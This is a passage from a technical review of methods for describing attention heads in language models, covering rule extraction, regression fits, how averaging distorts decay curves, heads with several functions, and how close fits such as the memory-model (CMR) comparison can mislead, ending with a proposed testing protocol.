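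The simplest rule is a skip-gram, which requires one token to appear somewhere before another. For example, a feature in GPT-2's first layer turns on at "then" when "If" came earlier. To find such rules, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 key features whose values most strongly promote the output feature. For each, they take the 100 query features that attend to it most. From these 10,000 pairs, they keep the most important and predict that the output feature will be active whenever any of those pairs occurs.

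About 100 skip-grams were enough to describe most features well, although the fits were worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared each feature's strongest examples with random texts in which the feature was inactive. Such a sample rarely includes the near misses that would expose a rule that is too broad.

Absence rules describe tokens that turn a feature off. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", unless the text contains "twitter". The value of "twitter" does not promote the feature, and the query "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" than to "://", so "twitter" takes attention away from the token that would have turned the feature on.

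Friedman and colleagues found such distractors for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. When they added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, the feature's activation fell further with each copy. Researchers who look only at the texts that activate a feature most would probably miss such a rule, because those texts don't contain the distractor.

They also found a few counting rules. One feature of head 10 in the first layer tends to be more active the more often "games" has appeared. This is plausible, since Gibson's kernel for that head is wide enough for a rough count.

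### Regression on named properties

If researchers already suspect which properties matter, they can fit a much smaller model. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that list a model's earlier answers, each with a numerical grade, and ask for a better one. For each head, they write the attention that example i receives as

w_i = β₀ + β_r r_i + β_p p_i + β_s s_i + ε_i

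where r_i is the example's grade, p_i its place in the list, s_i its similarity in meaning to the query, and ε_i the error. The reported R² ranges from 0.65 for Qwen3-4B to 0.78 for Llama3-70B.

Kaneko and Baldwin then divide the size of the grade's coefficient by the size of the largest of the three coefficients. The ratio averages 0.27 to 0.35 over all heads, depending on the model, and 0.79 to 0.89 in heads they selected because their scores rise with the grade. That selection makes the second result partly circular. Comparing coefficients also makes sense only if the three properties are on the same scale, and Kaneko and Baldwin do not say whether they standardised the properties.

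A more serious problem is that the prompts list the examples in ascending order of grade, so the effects of grade and position are hard to separate. As a check, Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the grades, and the correlation between grades and attention scores in the selected heads nearly vanished. They do not specify whether they compared the scores with the shuffled grades or the original ones. If they used the shuffled grades, the same thing would happen in a head that follows position. The R² is therefore better evidence that the three properties together predict attention than that grade in particular does.

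### Comparing the families

| Family | Free choices | Readability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Any Python function | High for short programs | Every head in four models, but many overlaps below 0.6 |
| Mean field | None fitted; about a million measured averages per head | Low as a whole, though single entries are clear | Queries of 1,000 types, about two thirds of the text; ignores word order |
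| Rules | A selection from 10,000 candidate pairs per feature | High for one rule, lower for a list of 100 | Most features, with worse fits in later layers |
| Regression | Four coefficients per head | High | One kind of prompt, and only properties chosen in advance |

The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its risk of overfitting. The mean field has by far the most parameters, but each is an average, and none is adjusted to improve a prediction. It also predicted GPT-2's average vectors well on documents not used to compute the averages. A ten-line program has few parameters, but the language model could have written many other programs, and Hayes and colleagues chose among thousands by their scores.

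We can't rank the families by their reported scores either, because overlap, cosine similarity and R² measure different things, and each of these studies describes a different quantity. A fair comparison would use each family to predict the full attention matrix of the same heads on the same held-out text, with the first-token rule and a distance curve as baselines.

Such a comparison could also include a model that combines position and content. One candidate, suggested by Gibson's factorisation of attention in GPT-2's first layer, is a distance curve multiplied by a table of type averages. The curve would add only one or two parameters to the table and make its predictions depend on word order.

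## What does averaging attention hide?

Nearly every fit described so far starts from an average over words, prompts or heads, and an average can have a shape that none of the cases in it has. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the current sentence and ignores everything before it. If the sentence so far is equally often 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens long, the head's average weight is 0.23 at distance 1, 0.11 at distance 3, 0.05 at distance 5 and 0.02 at distance 9. The average falls gradually with distance, even though the attention in every case is flat and drops to zero at the start of the sentence.

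Psychologists met this problem long before transformers existed. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter on fitting models of cognition, simulates 100 learners who guess at chance until a moment of insight, which varies widely between learners, and then improve at a steady rate. The average curve rises smoothly from the first trial, though no single learner's curve does, and it closely resembles the averages from an experiment on rats.

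### Exponentials that average to a power law

GPT-2's attention, averaged over all its heads, falls off roughly as a power law for about 50 tokens. Averaging alone could produce this shape. For example, suppose four heads have weights that decay exponentially, with decay lengths of 3, 10, 30 and 100 tokens. Each head's weights must sum to about 1, so a head with decay length τ starts at a weight of 1/τ. The table gives the weights in thousandths.

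| Distance | τ = 3 | τ = 10 | τ = 30 | τ = 100 | Average | 200/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 28.2 | 9.5 | 40.3 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 36.8 | 23.9 | 9.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 17.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The average roughly halves with each doubling of distance, as a power law with an exponent of 1 would. A straight line fitted to these five averages on log-log axes has an R² of 0.996, while an exponential fitted to their logarithms has an R² of 0.91. At distance 5, the two fastest-decaying heads contribute 77 percent of the total. By distance 80, they contribute almost nothing, and the slowest-decaying head contributes two thirds.

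More generally, if the decay lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the average is proportional to 1/d at distances well inside their range. GPT-2's average therefore isn't evidence that any single head follows a power law.

In one case the average is exactly a power law. Write each exponential as exp(−λd), where the decay rate λ is 1/τ, and let the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. It has a shape parameter k and a scale parameter θ, and its mean is kθ. The average over all rates is

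∫ exp(−λd) · λ^(k−1) exp(−λ/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k) dλ = (1 + θd)^(−k)

The two exponentials in the integral combine into exp(−λ(1 + θd)/θ). The integrand then has the form of another gamma distribution with scale θ/(1 + θd), so the integral is [θ/(1 + θd)]^k divided by θ^k.

The result is the shifted power law from the earlier table of curve families, with r = 1/θ. If k is 1 and θ is 0.1, the mean rate is 0.1 per token. The average falls to one half at distance 10 and one tenth at distance 90, whereas a single exponential with that rate falls to 0.37 and 0.0001. The formula assumes all the exponentials start at the same height. If each head's weights sum to 1 instead, faster decays start higher and the exponent becomes k + 1.

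*Power laws of learning and forgetting* gives this proof for learning curves. It adds that only gamma-distributed rates produce exactly this curve, but very different distributions come close. For example, rates spread evenly between zero and some maximum give an average that approaches 1/d. A power law fitted to an average is therefore weak evidence of how the individual rates vary. The average stays exactly exponential only if all the rates are identical. In simulations with widely varying rates, a power law fitted the average of more than a few learners better than an exponential did.

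### A rule for when averaging is safe

The psychologist William Estes worked out in 1956 which curves keep their shape when averaged. As *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* explains, a curve does so if each parameter either stands alone as a term or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal variable. Straight lines, logarithmic curves and quadratics meet this condition, but an exponential does not because its rate is in the exponent.

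The rule mattered for a well-known claim that people's speed at a task improves with practice according to a power law. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted each learner's data separately and found that an exponential fit better. They attributed the power law's popularity to averaged data. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, accept that explanation but criticize the exponential for assuming that improvement always slows down steadily. A delayed exponential fit better in most of the tasks they examined.

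Fitting each attention head separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because each head's curve still averages over many queries. Lu found that most heads in GPT-2 Medium follow a stretched exponential, but a head whose attention decays quickly for some words and slowly for others could produce a similar curve.

### Averaging scores and averaging weights

If a token receives a weight of 0.9 in one prompt and 0.1 in another, its average weight is 0.5. Averaging the logarithms of the weights and converting back gives 0.3, the geometric mean. A score is the logarithm of a weight plus a constant that is the same for every token the query can attend to, so averaging scores compares tokens by the geometric means of their weights.

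Average weights and average scores can peak at different lags. Suppose a head gives lag 1 a weight of 0.9 in one case out of ten and 0.001 in the rest, while lag 2 always gets 0.01. The mean weights are 0.091 and 0.01, so lag 1 appears to receive nine times as much attention. The geometric means are 0.002 and 0.01, so the average scores peak at lag 2. Average weights show where most of the attention goes, including in rare cases with large weights, while average scores are closer to how the head usually attends.

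The choice also determines the shape of a decay curve. When weights decay exponentially, scores fall in a straight line, and by Estes's rule, the average of straight lines is also a straight line. For the four heads in the table, the average score falls by 0.119 per token, which corresponds to a single exponential with a decay length of 8.4 tokens. Between distances 5 and 80, that exponential falls by a factor of about 7,600, while the average weight falls by a factor of 24.

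Li et al. and Mistry et al. both average scores, so their averaging doesn't produce a false power law in this way. But they fit those scores with nonlinear curves. In CMR, the parameter β_enc affects the score through ρ raised to the power of the lag, which fails Estes's test. If the steepness of a head's preference varies from word to word, the fitted β_enc may not describe any of the words.

### Heads with several jobs

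So far the individual cases have differed only in how fast attention decays. A head can also do quite different things in different contexts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a clear example in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Earlier research had identified this early-layer head as one that helps measure the width of a line of text. When they looked at its attention across a broad sample of text, they found three behaviours:

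| Behaviour | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Years | From "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model reads as two tokens | 1 |
| Split words | From "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" | Usually 1 |
| Line breaks | From one newline to an earlier newline | Varies with the length of the line |

To check that these three behaviours differ inside the head, they collected its queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where its output was largest. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. Luger and colleagues regard this kind of analysis as a way to generate hypotheses, because clusters may not correspond to anything that affects attention. A more direct test would be to split the head into three and show that the parts together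 reproduce the original.

Averaging attention by distance would merge the three jobs into one curve. Suppose half the relevant queries are years or split words, the other half are newlines after lines of 11 to 20 tokens, with each length equally common, and the head always puts 0.9 of its attention on its target. The average weight is then 0.45 at distance 1 and 0.045 at each distance from 11 to 20. This curve suggests a previous-token head that also attends weakly to more distant tokens, although at a newline the head puts little attention on the previous token. No distance curve could separate years from split words, because attention peaks at distance 1 for both.

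A correct list of behaviours can still leave out a surprising detail. When Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. An average over all years would show slightly weaker attention and hide the cutoff.

Mixtures like this may be common. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the operation it performs, leaving out attention sinks. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. The exact share depends on the list of operations, and a head that performs a single operation missing from the list would also look like a mixture. Kadem and Zheng cite earlier work that found a head with several functions in a model of only four layers, and they suggest that heads in larger models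 have even more.

Some heads are hard to classify. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was known for picking out the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, more general job, finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. They are not fully convinced, partly because they cannot yet describe the job precisely enough to test it.

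### How the prompt decides the average

What a head appears to do on average depends on how often the text triggers each of its functions. A list of common words with no line breaks, years or split words would trigger none of the line-width head's three functions.

Prompts made of repeated random tokens, such as the one Li and colleagues use, remove the ordinary statistics of language, but they also leave a head little to match except identical tokens. Luger and colleagues found induction heads that match more loosely. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the words rhyme, and predicts another line break. Others match translations, antonyms, or relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle". An average over a random list would miss these abilities because the list contains few such pairs.

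Repeating a list once also ties lag to distance, because the distance back to a token is the length of the list minus the lag. In Li and colleagues' prompt, a token at lag 1 is always 99 tokens back, so a head that attended most to tokens 99 back would have the same peak as an induction head. Using lists of several lengths would separate the two heads, because the induction head's peak would stay at lag 1 while the other head's would move.

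Mistry and colleagues instead used the curves' shape to separate recency from contiguity, subtracting a straight line from each curve. This worked for models trained on WikiText-103. In models trained on FineWeb, many induction heads had profiles that curved over a wide range of lags. There was no straight line to subtract, so the researchers did not calculate a recency slope or a decay length.

The missing fits matter because the FineWeb models had much stronger induction heads, measured by the share of a head's attention that goes to the token after a match. Averaged over the heads that Mistry and colleagues selected, this share was 0.0007 in untrained models, 0.0024 after training on WikiText-103, and 0.05 after training on the larger FineWeb sample. The short decay lengths they report therefore come from the models with weaker induction heads.

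It isn't clear what made the FineWeb curves more complicated. Each prompt used the 500 most frequent tokens of the model's own training data, so the prompt changed along with the training text. The FineWeb models also trained for longer. Testing every model on both token lists would at least show whether the prompts were responsible.

A narrow set of prompts can also make a head look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one city is foreign. In 98 percent of them, one head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. In ordinary text, the same head's attention was much harder to explain. It sometimes attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", apparently because an earlier head had added information about Zambia at that position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory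 Coast" with "Zambia", the attention dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. Averaging by token would count this as attention to "a" without showing the reason for it.

Some averages carry over from one text to another. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, multiplied each attention weight by the size of what the head would copy and calculated each head's share of the model's total, for 67 models on 170 documents from 17 kinds of text. The shares on one document had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the model's shares on the other documents. However, a head's share would stay the same if it copied equally large values from somewhere else, so stable shares don't imply that the head's distance or lag curve is stable.

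### Keeping the cases apart

The simplest remedy is to report how much the cases vary. Li and colleagues' plot for head 1 of layer 5 has error bars, but they show the standard error, which measures the precision of the estimated mean. With 90 to 100 words at each lag, the standard deviation between words is about ten times larger. An error bar of 0.2 would mean that scores typically differ from the mean by 2, enough to change a token's unnormalised weight by a factor of seven. Plotting quantiles or a sample of individual curves would also show whether the cases fall into groups.

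A second remedy is to fit each prompt or head separately and compare the parameters. For the four heads in the table, this would recover the decay lengths 3, 10, 30 and 100 instead of a power law that describes none of them. Separate fits are noisier because each uses less data. *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) compares the risks of the two approaches for estimating a model's parameters. Fitting one prompt at a time is a reasonable compromise for attention heads, since a prompt of 100 repeated words still averages out much of the effect of any one word.

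If a single summary curve is necessary, averaging quantiles can preserve the shape. This means finding the distance within which half of each head's attention lies, the distance for 90 percent, and so on, then averaging each of these distances over the heads. For the four exponentials, the averages are 24.8 and 82.3 tokens, exactly those of an exponential with a decay length of 35.75, the mean of the four decay lengths. Averaging their scores instead gave a decay length of 8.4. Both summaries are exponential, so a decay length is hard to interpret unless researchers also report how they averaged.

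None of this helps when a head has several jobs, because a mean of unrelated behaviours is uninformative however carefully it is calculated. The cases first need sorting, by token type or by clustering the head's queries and keys. The mean-field deviation of Adler and colleagues could help find texts where a head departs from its usual behaviour. Sorting the line-width head's cases would separate three jobs. Two would need no curve, because the target is nearly always the previous token. The third would have a peak that moves with the length of the line, and "attend to an earlier newline" would describe it more simply than any function of distance.

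## How can a close fit mislead?

A formula can closely match a head's average curve and still be a poor account of the head, even when the cases were sorted before averaging so that the curve describes something the head really does. Psychologists have the same difficulty with models of memory and perception. In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argued that a good fit is weak support for a theory unless readers also know which results the theory rules out, how variable the data are, and whether the excluded results were plausible. Pitt and Myung added in *When a Good Fit Can Be Bad* (2002) that a complicated model can fit better than its rivals by matching noise. They recommended judging models by how well they predict new data.

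### Overfitting and flexibility

A measured curve combines a stable pattern with noise from the particular words and prompts. A model overfits when it matches the noise along with the pattern, so that it fits the data at hand better than new data from the same source. A model is too flexible when it can closely fit almost any curve that the head could plausibly have produced.

More data reduces overfitting, but it doesn't make a model family less flexible. Averaging a head's curve over 10,000 prompts would remove almost all the noise. A model family that can reproduce every smooth peak would still fit the curve, and we would learn only that the curve has a smooth peak.

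The simplest check is to leave out one point, fit the curve to the others and predict the missing one. The table shows the results, in thousandths, for the five GPT-2 averages in the earlier worked example. It compares the exponential and the power law, which have two parameters each, with a cubic polynomial, which has four. The last row gives the root mean square error of the five predictions.

| Distance left out | Measured weight | Cubic | Exponential | Power law |
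|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.37 | 14.87 | 11.63 | 18.18 |
| 10 | 8.86 | 9.74 | 10.84 | 8.97 |
| 15 | 5.86 | 5.27 | 7.06 | 5.89 |
| 20 | 4.49 | 5.37 | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| 25 | 3.40 | −0.10 | 2.54 | 3.52 |
| Typical error | | 2.30 | 3.21 | 0.14 |

A cubic can pass through any four points, so its R² on the points used for fitting is always 1. But its typical error on the left-out point is 16 times that of the power law, and at distance 25 it predicts a negative attention weight, which is impossible. The exponential does even worse on the left-out point because it is too rigid to follow the data, although its R² on all five points was a fairly high 0.92.

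The position of the missing point also matters. The point at distance 15 had neighbours on both sides, and even the cubic came within 0.6 of it, as did the other two curves. Predicting an end point requires extrapolation, which is a harder test and usually more informative.

### Eleven points and four parameters

In the memory-model fit, CMR has four parameters and thousands of candidate curves to match a head's eleven average scores. Li and colleagues used all eleven lags to choose the best curve and reported its error on the same eleven. They did not report predictions for lags or prompts left out of the fit. They repeated the analysis in twelve models, which makes the result unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-2. But they fitted new parameters to every head, so the repetition does not test whether a fitted curve predicts data left out of the fit.

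Ordinary overfitting is probably a minor problem here. Each score averages over 90 to 100 words, so the noise in a strong induction head's curve should be small compared with its peak. Flexibility is the greater concern, and it can be examined directly in CMR's equations.

In the earlier worked recall, with γ_FT at 0 and both βs equal, the activations far into a repeated list approached ρ^|lag − 1|. If the βs differ and γ_FT is still 0, the activations are instead proportional to

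ρ_enc^(lag − 1) at lags of 1 and above

ρ_rec^(1 − lag) at lags of 1 and below

where ρ_enc = √(1 − β_enc²) and ρ_rec = √(1 − β_rec²). This is an exponential on each side of a peak at lag +1. One parameter sets the decline on the forward side and another sets the decline on the backward side.

Anyone could write down the same two-sided exponential without a theory of memory, and it would fit this kind of prompt exactly as well as CMR does at this setting. A close fit is therefore no reason to prefer the memory theory to the plain curve.

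Second, the two sides of the fitted curve can take any steepness. If β_enc is 0.9 and β_rec is 0.5, the activation relative to the peak is 0.19 at lag +3 but 0.75 at lag −1, although both lags are two steps from the peak. Averaged over five lags on each side of zero, this curve favours earlier words, the reverse of the human pattern. A small CMR distance therefore does not by itself show that a head has forward asymmetry. The evidence for forward asymmetry comes from the curves themselves and from the fitted parameters, since Li and colleagues found that β_rec ended up higher than β_enc.

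At this setting, CMR still cannot produce two separate peaks, a dip at lag +1, or a decline that is linear on both sides. But few people would have expected an induction head to have any of these shapes, so by Roberts and Pashler's standard the fit was not much of a test of the model.

The parameters can also compensate for one another. β_rec is hard to separate from the scale, and also from γ_FT, because β_rec and γ_FT both affect the backward side of the curve. The forward decline depends mostly on β_enc, so the fitted value of β_enc is the easiest to trust. Li and colleagues did not report testing whether their procedure can recover known parameter values.

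### A threshold chosen after the fact

To count CMR-like heads, Li and colleagues used a distance cutoff of 0.5, which they chose after examining the heads. The distances in GPT-2 fell roughly into two groups, one with a peak near 0.1 and a tail reaching about 1, and another spread around 2.4. They also looked at individual curves and found that heads with a distance near 1, and many with distances of 0.6 to 0.8, did not resemble human recall.

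This is a sensible way to explore data, but it makes one conclusion partly circular. Li and colleagues placed the threshold where the curves stopped looking human, so the heads below it were bound to look fairly human. Their finding about how these heads are distributed across layers depends less on the threshold. They found no qualitative difference in that distribution when they used 0.1 instead of 0.5.

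A rough calculation with pure noise shows that the stricter threshold of 0.1 is much more convincing than 0.5. A linear model with four coefficients, one of them a constant, explains 30 percent of the variance on average when fitted to eleven independent random values, which gives a distance of 0.7. The distance would fall below 0.5 in about 16 percent of cases, or 23 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, but below 0.1 in fewer than one case in a thousand. These figures are only a guide, because CMR is not linear and has no free constant. Scores at neighbouring lags also tend to be similar, and a smooth model can match smooth random curves more easily than it can match independent values.

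The 0.5 threshold also calls for caution because Li and colleagues were already using it in the first version of their paper, before they began dividing the error by the variance. A head with a squared error of 0.5 has a normalised distance of 0.125 if its variance is 4, but 2 if its variance is 0.25. The same number is therefore a different cutoff in each version.

Distances around 2.4 are odd. If the variance in the formula is the variance across lags, a horizontal line at the head's mean score has a distance of 1, so CMR fits a head at 2.4 worse than that line does. This can happen because CMR has no additive constant and its activations are never negative, whereas attention scores can be. Some heads could therefore fail the threshold only because of the overall level of their scores.

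### A baseline no better than a flat line

A distance of 0.1 means little without something to compare it with. Li and colleagues used a bell curve with four coefficients:

g(lag) = c₁ exp[−(lag − c₂)² / (2c₃²)] + c₄

Here c₁ is the height of the bell, c₂ its centre, c₃ its width and c₄ its baseline. They ranked the heads of all twelve models by how closely each follows the induction pattern and averaged the distances within each of four overlapping groups.

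| Heads included | CMR distance | Gaussian distance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Top 50 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Top 100 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Top 200 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The Gaussian family, which CMR appears to beat by a very large margin, includes a flat line, with c₁ set to 0 and c₄ set to the head's mean score. The average squared error of that line is, by definition, the variance of the scores across lags. If the formula uses that variance, the flat line's distance is exactly 1 for every head, so the Gaussians in the table did almost no better than a flat line.

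That is hard to believe of induction heads, whose scores peak at lag +1. An ideal induction head would have one high score at lag +1 and equal low scores elsewhere. A Gaussian centred at 1 with a width of 0.3 falls to 0.4 percent of its height one lag away, so it matches this spike almost perfectly, with a distance between the two of less than 0.0001.

Gaussians also fit less extreme curves well. The next table gives the distances of Gaussians fitted to CMR's own curves, with both βs at 0.7 and γ_FT at 0. The first curve is the two-sided exponential that CMR produces on a repeated list. The second includes only the contribution of the repeated word. That contribution is zero at lag 0 and below and jumps to its maximum at lag +1, which is difficult for a bell curve to match.

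| Curve | Flat line | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Single spike at lag +1 | 1 | Below 0.0001 |
| CMR, two-sided | 1 | 0.04 |
| CMR, forward side only | 1 | Below 0.25 |

A head that closely follows any of these curves should have a Gaussian distance well below 1. The Gaussian's distance for the two-sided curve is as small as those Li and colleagues report for CMR on real heads.

Li and colleagues do not specify whether they used the variance of the average scores across lags or the variance between words at each lag, and their notation could mean either. If they used the second, a flat line would have no special value, and the four Gaussian averages would be close to 1 by coincidence. The estimate that CMR accounts for 88 to 95 percent of the variance in these heads would no longer hold.

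The first reading explains the numbers better, but it implies that the search for the best Gaussian usually ended at a nearly flat curve. This can happen when a numerical search starts from a poor guess for the centre or width. In a variant of the first reading, the variance is calculated by dividing by ten instead of eleven, as statisticians often do for small samples. A flat line would then have a distance of 0.91, and all four averages are above that, although no properly optimised Gaussian could exceed it.

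Li and colleagues have released their code, so rerunning the baseline from several starting points would quickly resolve the matter. Until someone does, the comparison is good evidence that CMR describes strong induction heads better than a flat line does, but not that it beats other curves with a peak.

The CMR average of 0.05 for the top 50 heads is also questionable. The top 50 include the top 20, so for the average to fall from 0.11 to 0.05, the heads ranked 21 to 50 would need an average distance of about 0.02 at most, while the next 50 would average about 0.19. This pattern is possible, but a misprint seems at least as likely.

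### Choosing from a library of programs

Flexibility can also come from having many candidates rather than many parameters. Hayes and colleagues, for example, picked the best program for each head from a shared library. In GPT-2 Small, the best program for 138 of the 144 heads (95.8 percent) had been written for a different head. In TinyLlama, the same was true of all but one of the 704 heads (99.9 percent).

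The search made a large difference to the scores that Hayes and colleagues report in their appendix.

| Model | Program written for the head | Best program in the library |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.28 | 0.67 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates inflates the score, even when all of them are equally good. Suppose 144 programs have the same true overlap with a head, and their measured overlaps vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured overlap will typically exceed the true one by about 0.05. With 704 programs, the excess grows to about 0.06.

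Chance on this scale cannot account for gains of 0.15 and 0.39. A better explanation, from Hayes and colleagues, is that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. A rule such as "attend to the first token" will fit any head with a strong attention sink better than a detailed but mistaken program does. It is legitimate to describe a head with a rule borrowed from another. But the language model evidently did not infer most heads' behaviour from the examples it was given, since its program for a given head was nearly always worse than one it had written for a different head.

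A program written for head A may match head B only because both heads attend mostly to the first token. The program's other conditions may reflect A's examples, so they are not reliable evidence about B. To find out which parts of the program matter, researchers could delete its lines one at a time and check whether the overlap on new text falls.

A clean estimate of fit needs three sets of text: one for writing the programs, one for choosing among them and one for the final score. Hayes and colleagues use held-out stories both to choose and to evaluate programs, but they do not make clear whether the final scores come from stories that were not used to choose the programs. Their main text and appendix also report different averages (0.69 and 0.61 for GPT-2). The difference is larger than the inflation expected from chance in the example above, so it matters which figure is right.

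### When the text changes

Held-out stories from the same collection test for overfitting, but they cannot show how a fit behaves on a different kind of text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers whose task they could control completely.

The task was to complete strings of brackets in which every closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket still open. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The training set had 200,000 strings, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The transformer had two layers with one attention head each. The first head attended broadly, which allowed the model to compute how deeply nested each position was. The second used this depth to attend to the bracket that needed closing.

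Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways. The first kept only the few directions in which the head's queries and keys vary most. The second sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. Both used a sample of 1,000 training strings. The third, which needed no data, gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token, since the head already concentrated nearly all its attention on one token.

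They then ran the simplified models on several collections of 20,000 new strings. Some had the same arrangements of opening and closing brackets as the training strings but different bracket types. Others had new arrangements or deeper nesting. For each collection, they measured how far the simplified model's attention pattern differed from the original model's and how often the two models made the same prediction.

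When the queries and keys were reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100 percent of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model differed from it considerably. The simplification that used clusters had the same weakness. Anyone who studied the head through these simplifications would have underestimated what the model had learned.

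The third simplification, which put all the attention on one token, erred in the other direction. It matched the original model well on everything except deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. The original's attention must sometimes have spread over several brackets at these depths, and the simplification removed this flaw along with the detail.

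Larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code gave similar results. The simplified versions were less faithful on other programming languages than on Java. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, and Friedman and colleagues suggest it is largest where a model must use one particular feature precisely. An error in one local clue matters less when many others point to the same answer.

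These simplifications still start from the head's actual queries and keys, which a decay curve or a short program discards entirely. There is therefore no reason to expect a curve or program to carry over more reliably. The gaps were also largest on tasks that require attending to one particular token, which is an induction head's main job.

A description of a model's attention can predict its behaviour on new data without explaining that behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Victoria Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers on an artificial classification task that several different rules could solve. The models gave the same answers on familiar inputs but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. Models whose attention reflected the nested structure of familiar inputs tended to follow the rule based on that structure when given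 unfamiliar inputs. This held even where ablation suggested that the model did not use those attention patterns to apply the rule.

### A protocol for testing a fit

Most of the remedies involve running the model on more prompts, which takes little compute. The memory-model fit is a convenient example, but the same steps apply to decay curves and programs.

The researcher first writes down what would count as success, including the families of curves, the error measure, the range of lags and any threshold. Lu did this for the decay curves of GPT-2 Medium. The prediction failed, but it was more informative than a curve chosen afterwards would have been. If the threshold has to come from the data, the researcher can set it on half of the heads and apply it to the other half.

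If the prompts use thirty random word orders, the researcher could fit the parameters on ten, choose among families on another ten and report the error on the last ten. The word lists should differ too, so that a head's response to particular words is not mistaken for an effect of lag. The researcher can also measure how well the average curve from one set of prompts predicts the curve from another. A smooth formula is unlikely to predict much better than that average, and one that predicts much worse has missed something systematic.

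Leaving out lags tests the curve's shape more severely than leaving out prompts, because the curve must predict scores at lags that were not used to fit it. CMR fitted to lags from −5 to +5 also predicts scores at lags of 6 to 20. With β_enc at 0.7, its activation at lag +10 is about 5 percent of the peak, so the curve should be almost flat from there on. Mistry and colleagues found that scores in their models kept rising gently towards the end of the list, a trend that is hard to see in only the eleven lags around the match.

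Researchers should fit rival families as carefully as the one they favour. For CMR, the most important rivals are the two-sided exponential and a Gaussian fitted from many starting points. Before fitting a rival to real heads, researchers should test the search by generating curves from that rival, adding a little noise and confirming that the search recovers them. They can then fit each family to curves generated by the others to see how easily it imitates them, which is a better guide to flexibility than counting parameters.

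If there are too few points to leave any out, a penalty for complexity is the next best option. The Akaike information criterion needs a correction for small samples, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters, including the variance of the noise. With eleven points, the total penalty is 22 for a four-parameter curve and 9.4 for a two-parameter curve. The criterion therefore prefers the four-parameter curve only if it reduces the sum of squared residuals by more than 68 percent. The penalty still assumes independent errors, and it is the same for all four-parameter families, however flexible they are.

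Any conclusion that relies on the fitted parameters needs a parameter recovery test. The researcher picks known values of β_enc, β_rec, γ_FT and the scale, generates a curve from them, adds as much noise as real heads show, and runs the usual fit. Repeating this across the grid gives the typical error in each parameter. If a true β_rec of 0.5 often comes back as 0.8, fitted values in the human range of 0.5 to 0.8 are not evidence of a resemblance to people.

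The fit also needs a null, meaning the results it gives when there is nothing to find. Untrained models are a natural choice, since their heads have the right architecture but no learned behaviour. Pythia's developers released copies from before training, and the same grid of CMR curves could be fitted to them. Another null could come from shuffling a trained head's eleven scores among the lags and refitting CMR, repeated a thousand times. If many untrained or shuffled curves have distances below 0.5, that threshold is too high.

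The hardest test changes the situation and keeps the parameters fixed. For CMR, the second pass could present the words in a new random order. The words just before the current one would then no longer be its old neighbours. With both βs at 0.7 and γ_FT at 0, CMR predicts that the backward side of the curve will disappear:

| Lag | Activation, original order | Activation, new order |
|---|---|---|
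| −1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| +1 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| +2 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| +3 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

Context left over from earlier words would add a small, roughly equal amount at every lag in the new order. The plain two-sided exponential makes no prediction here because it has no term for the order of the second pass. A head that only compares the current token with the token before each possible target should have the same curve in both orders. If the backward side of a real head's curve remains after the words are reordered, carried-over context does not produce it, however closely CMR fitted the original curve.

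## Does the model rely on what the fit describes?

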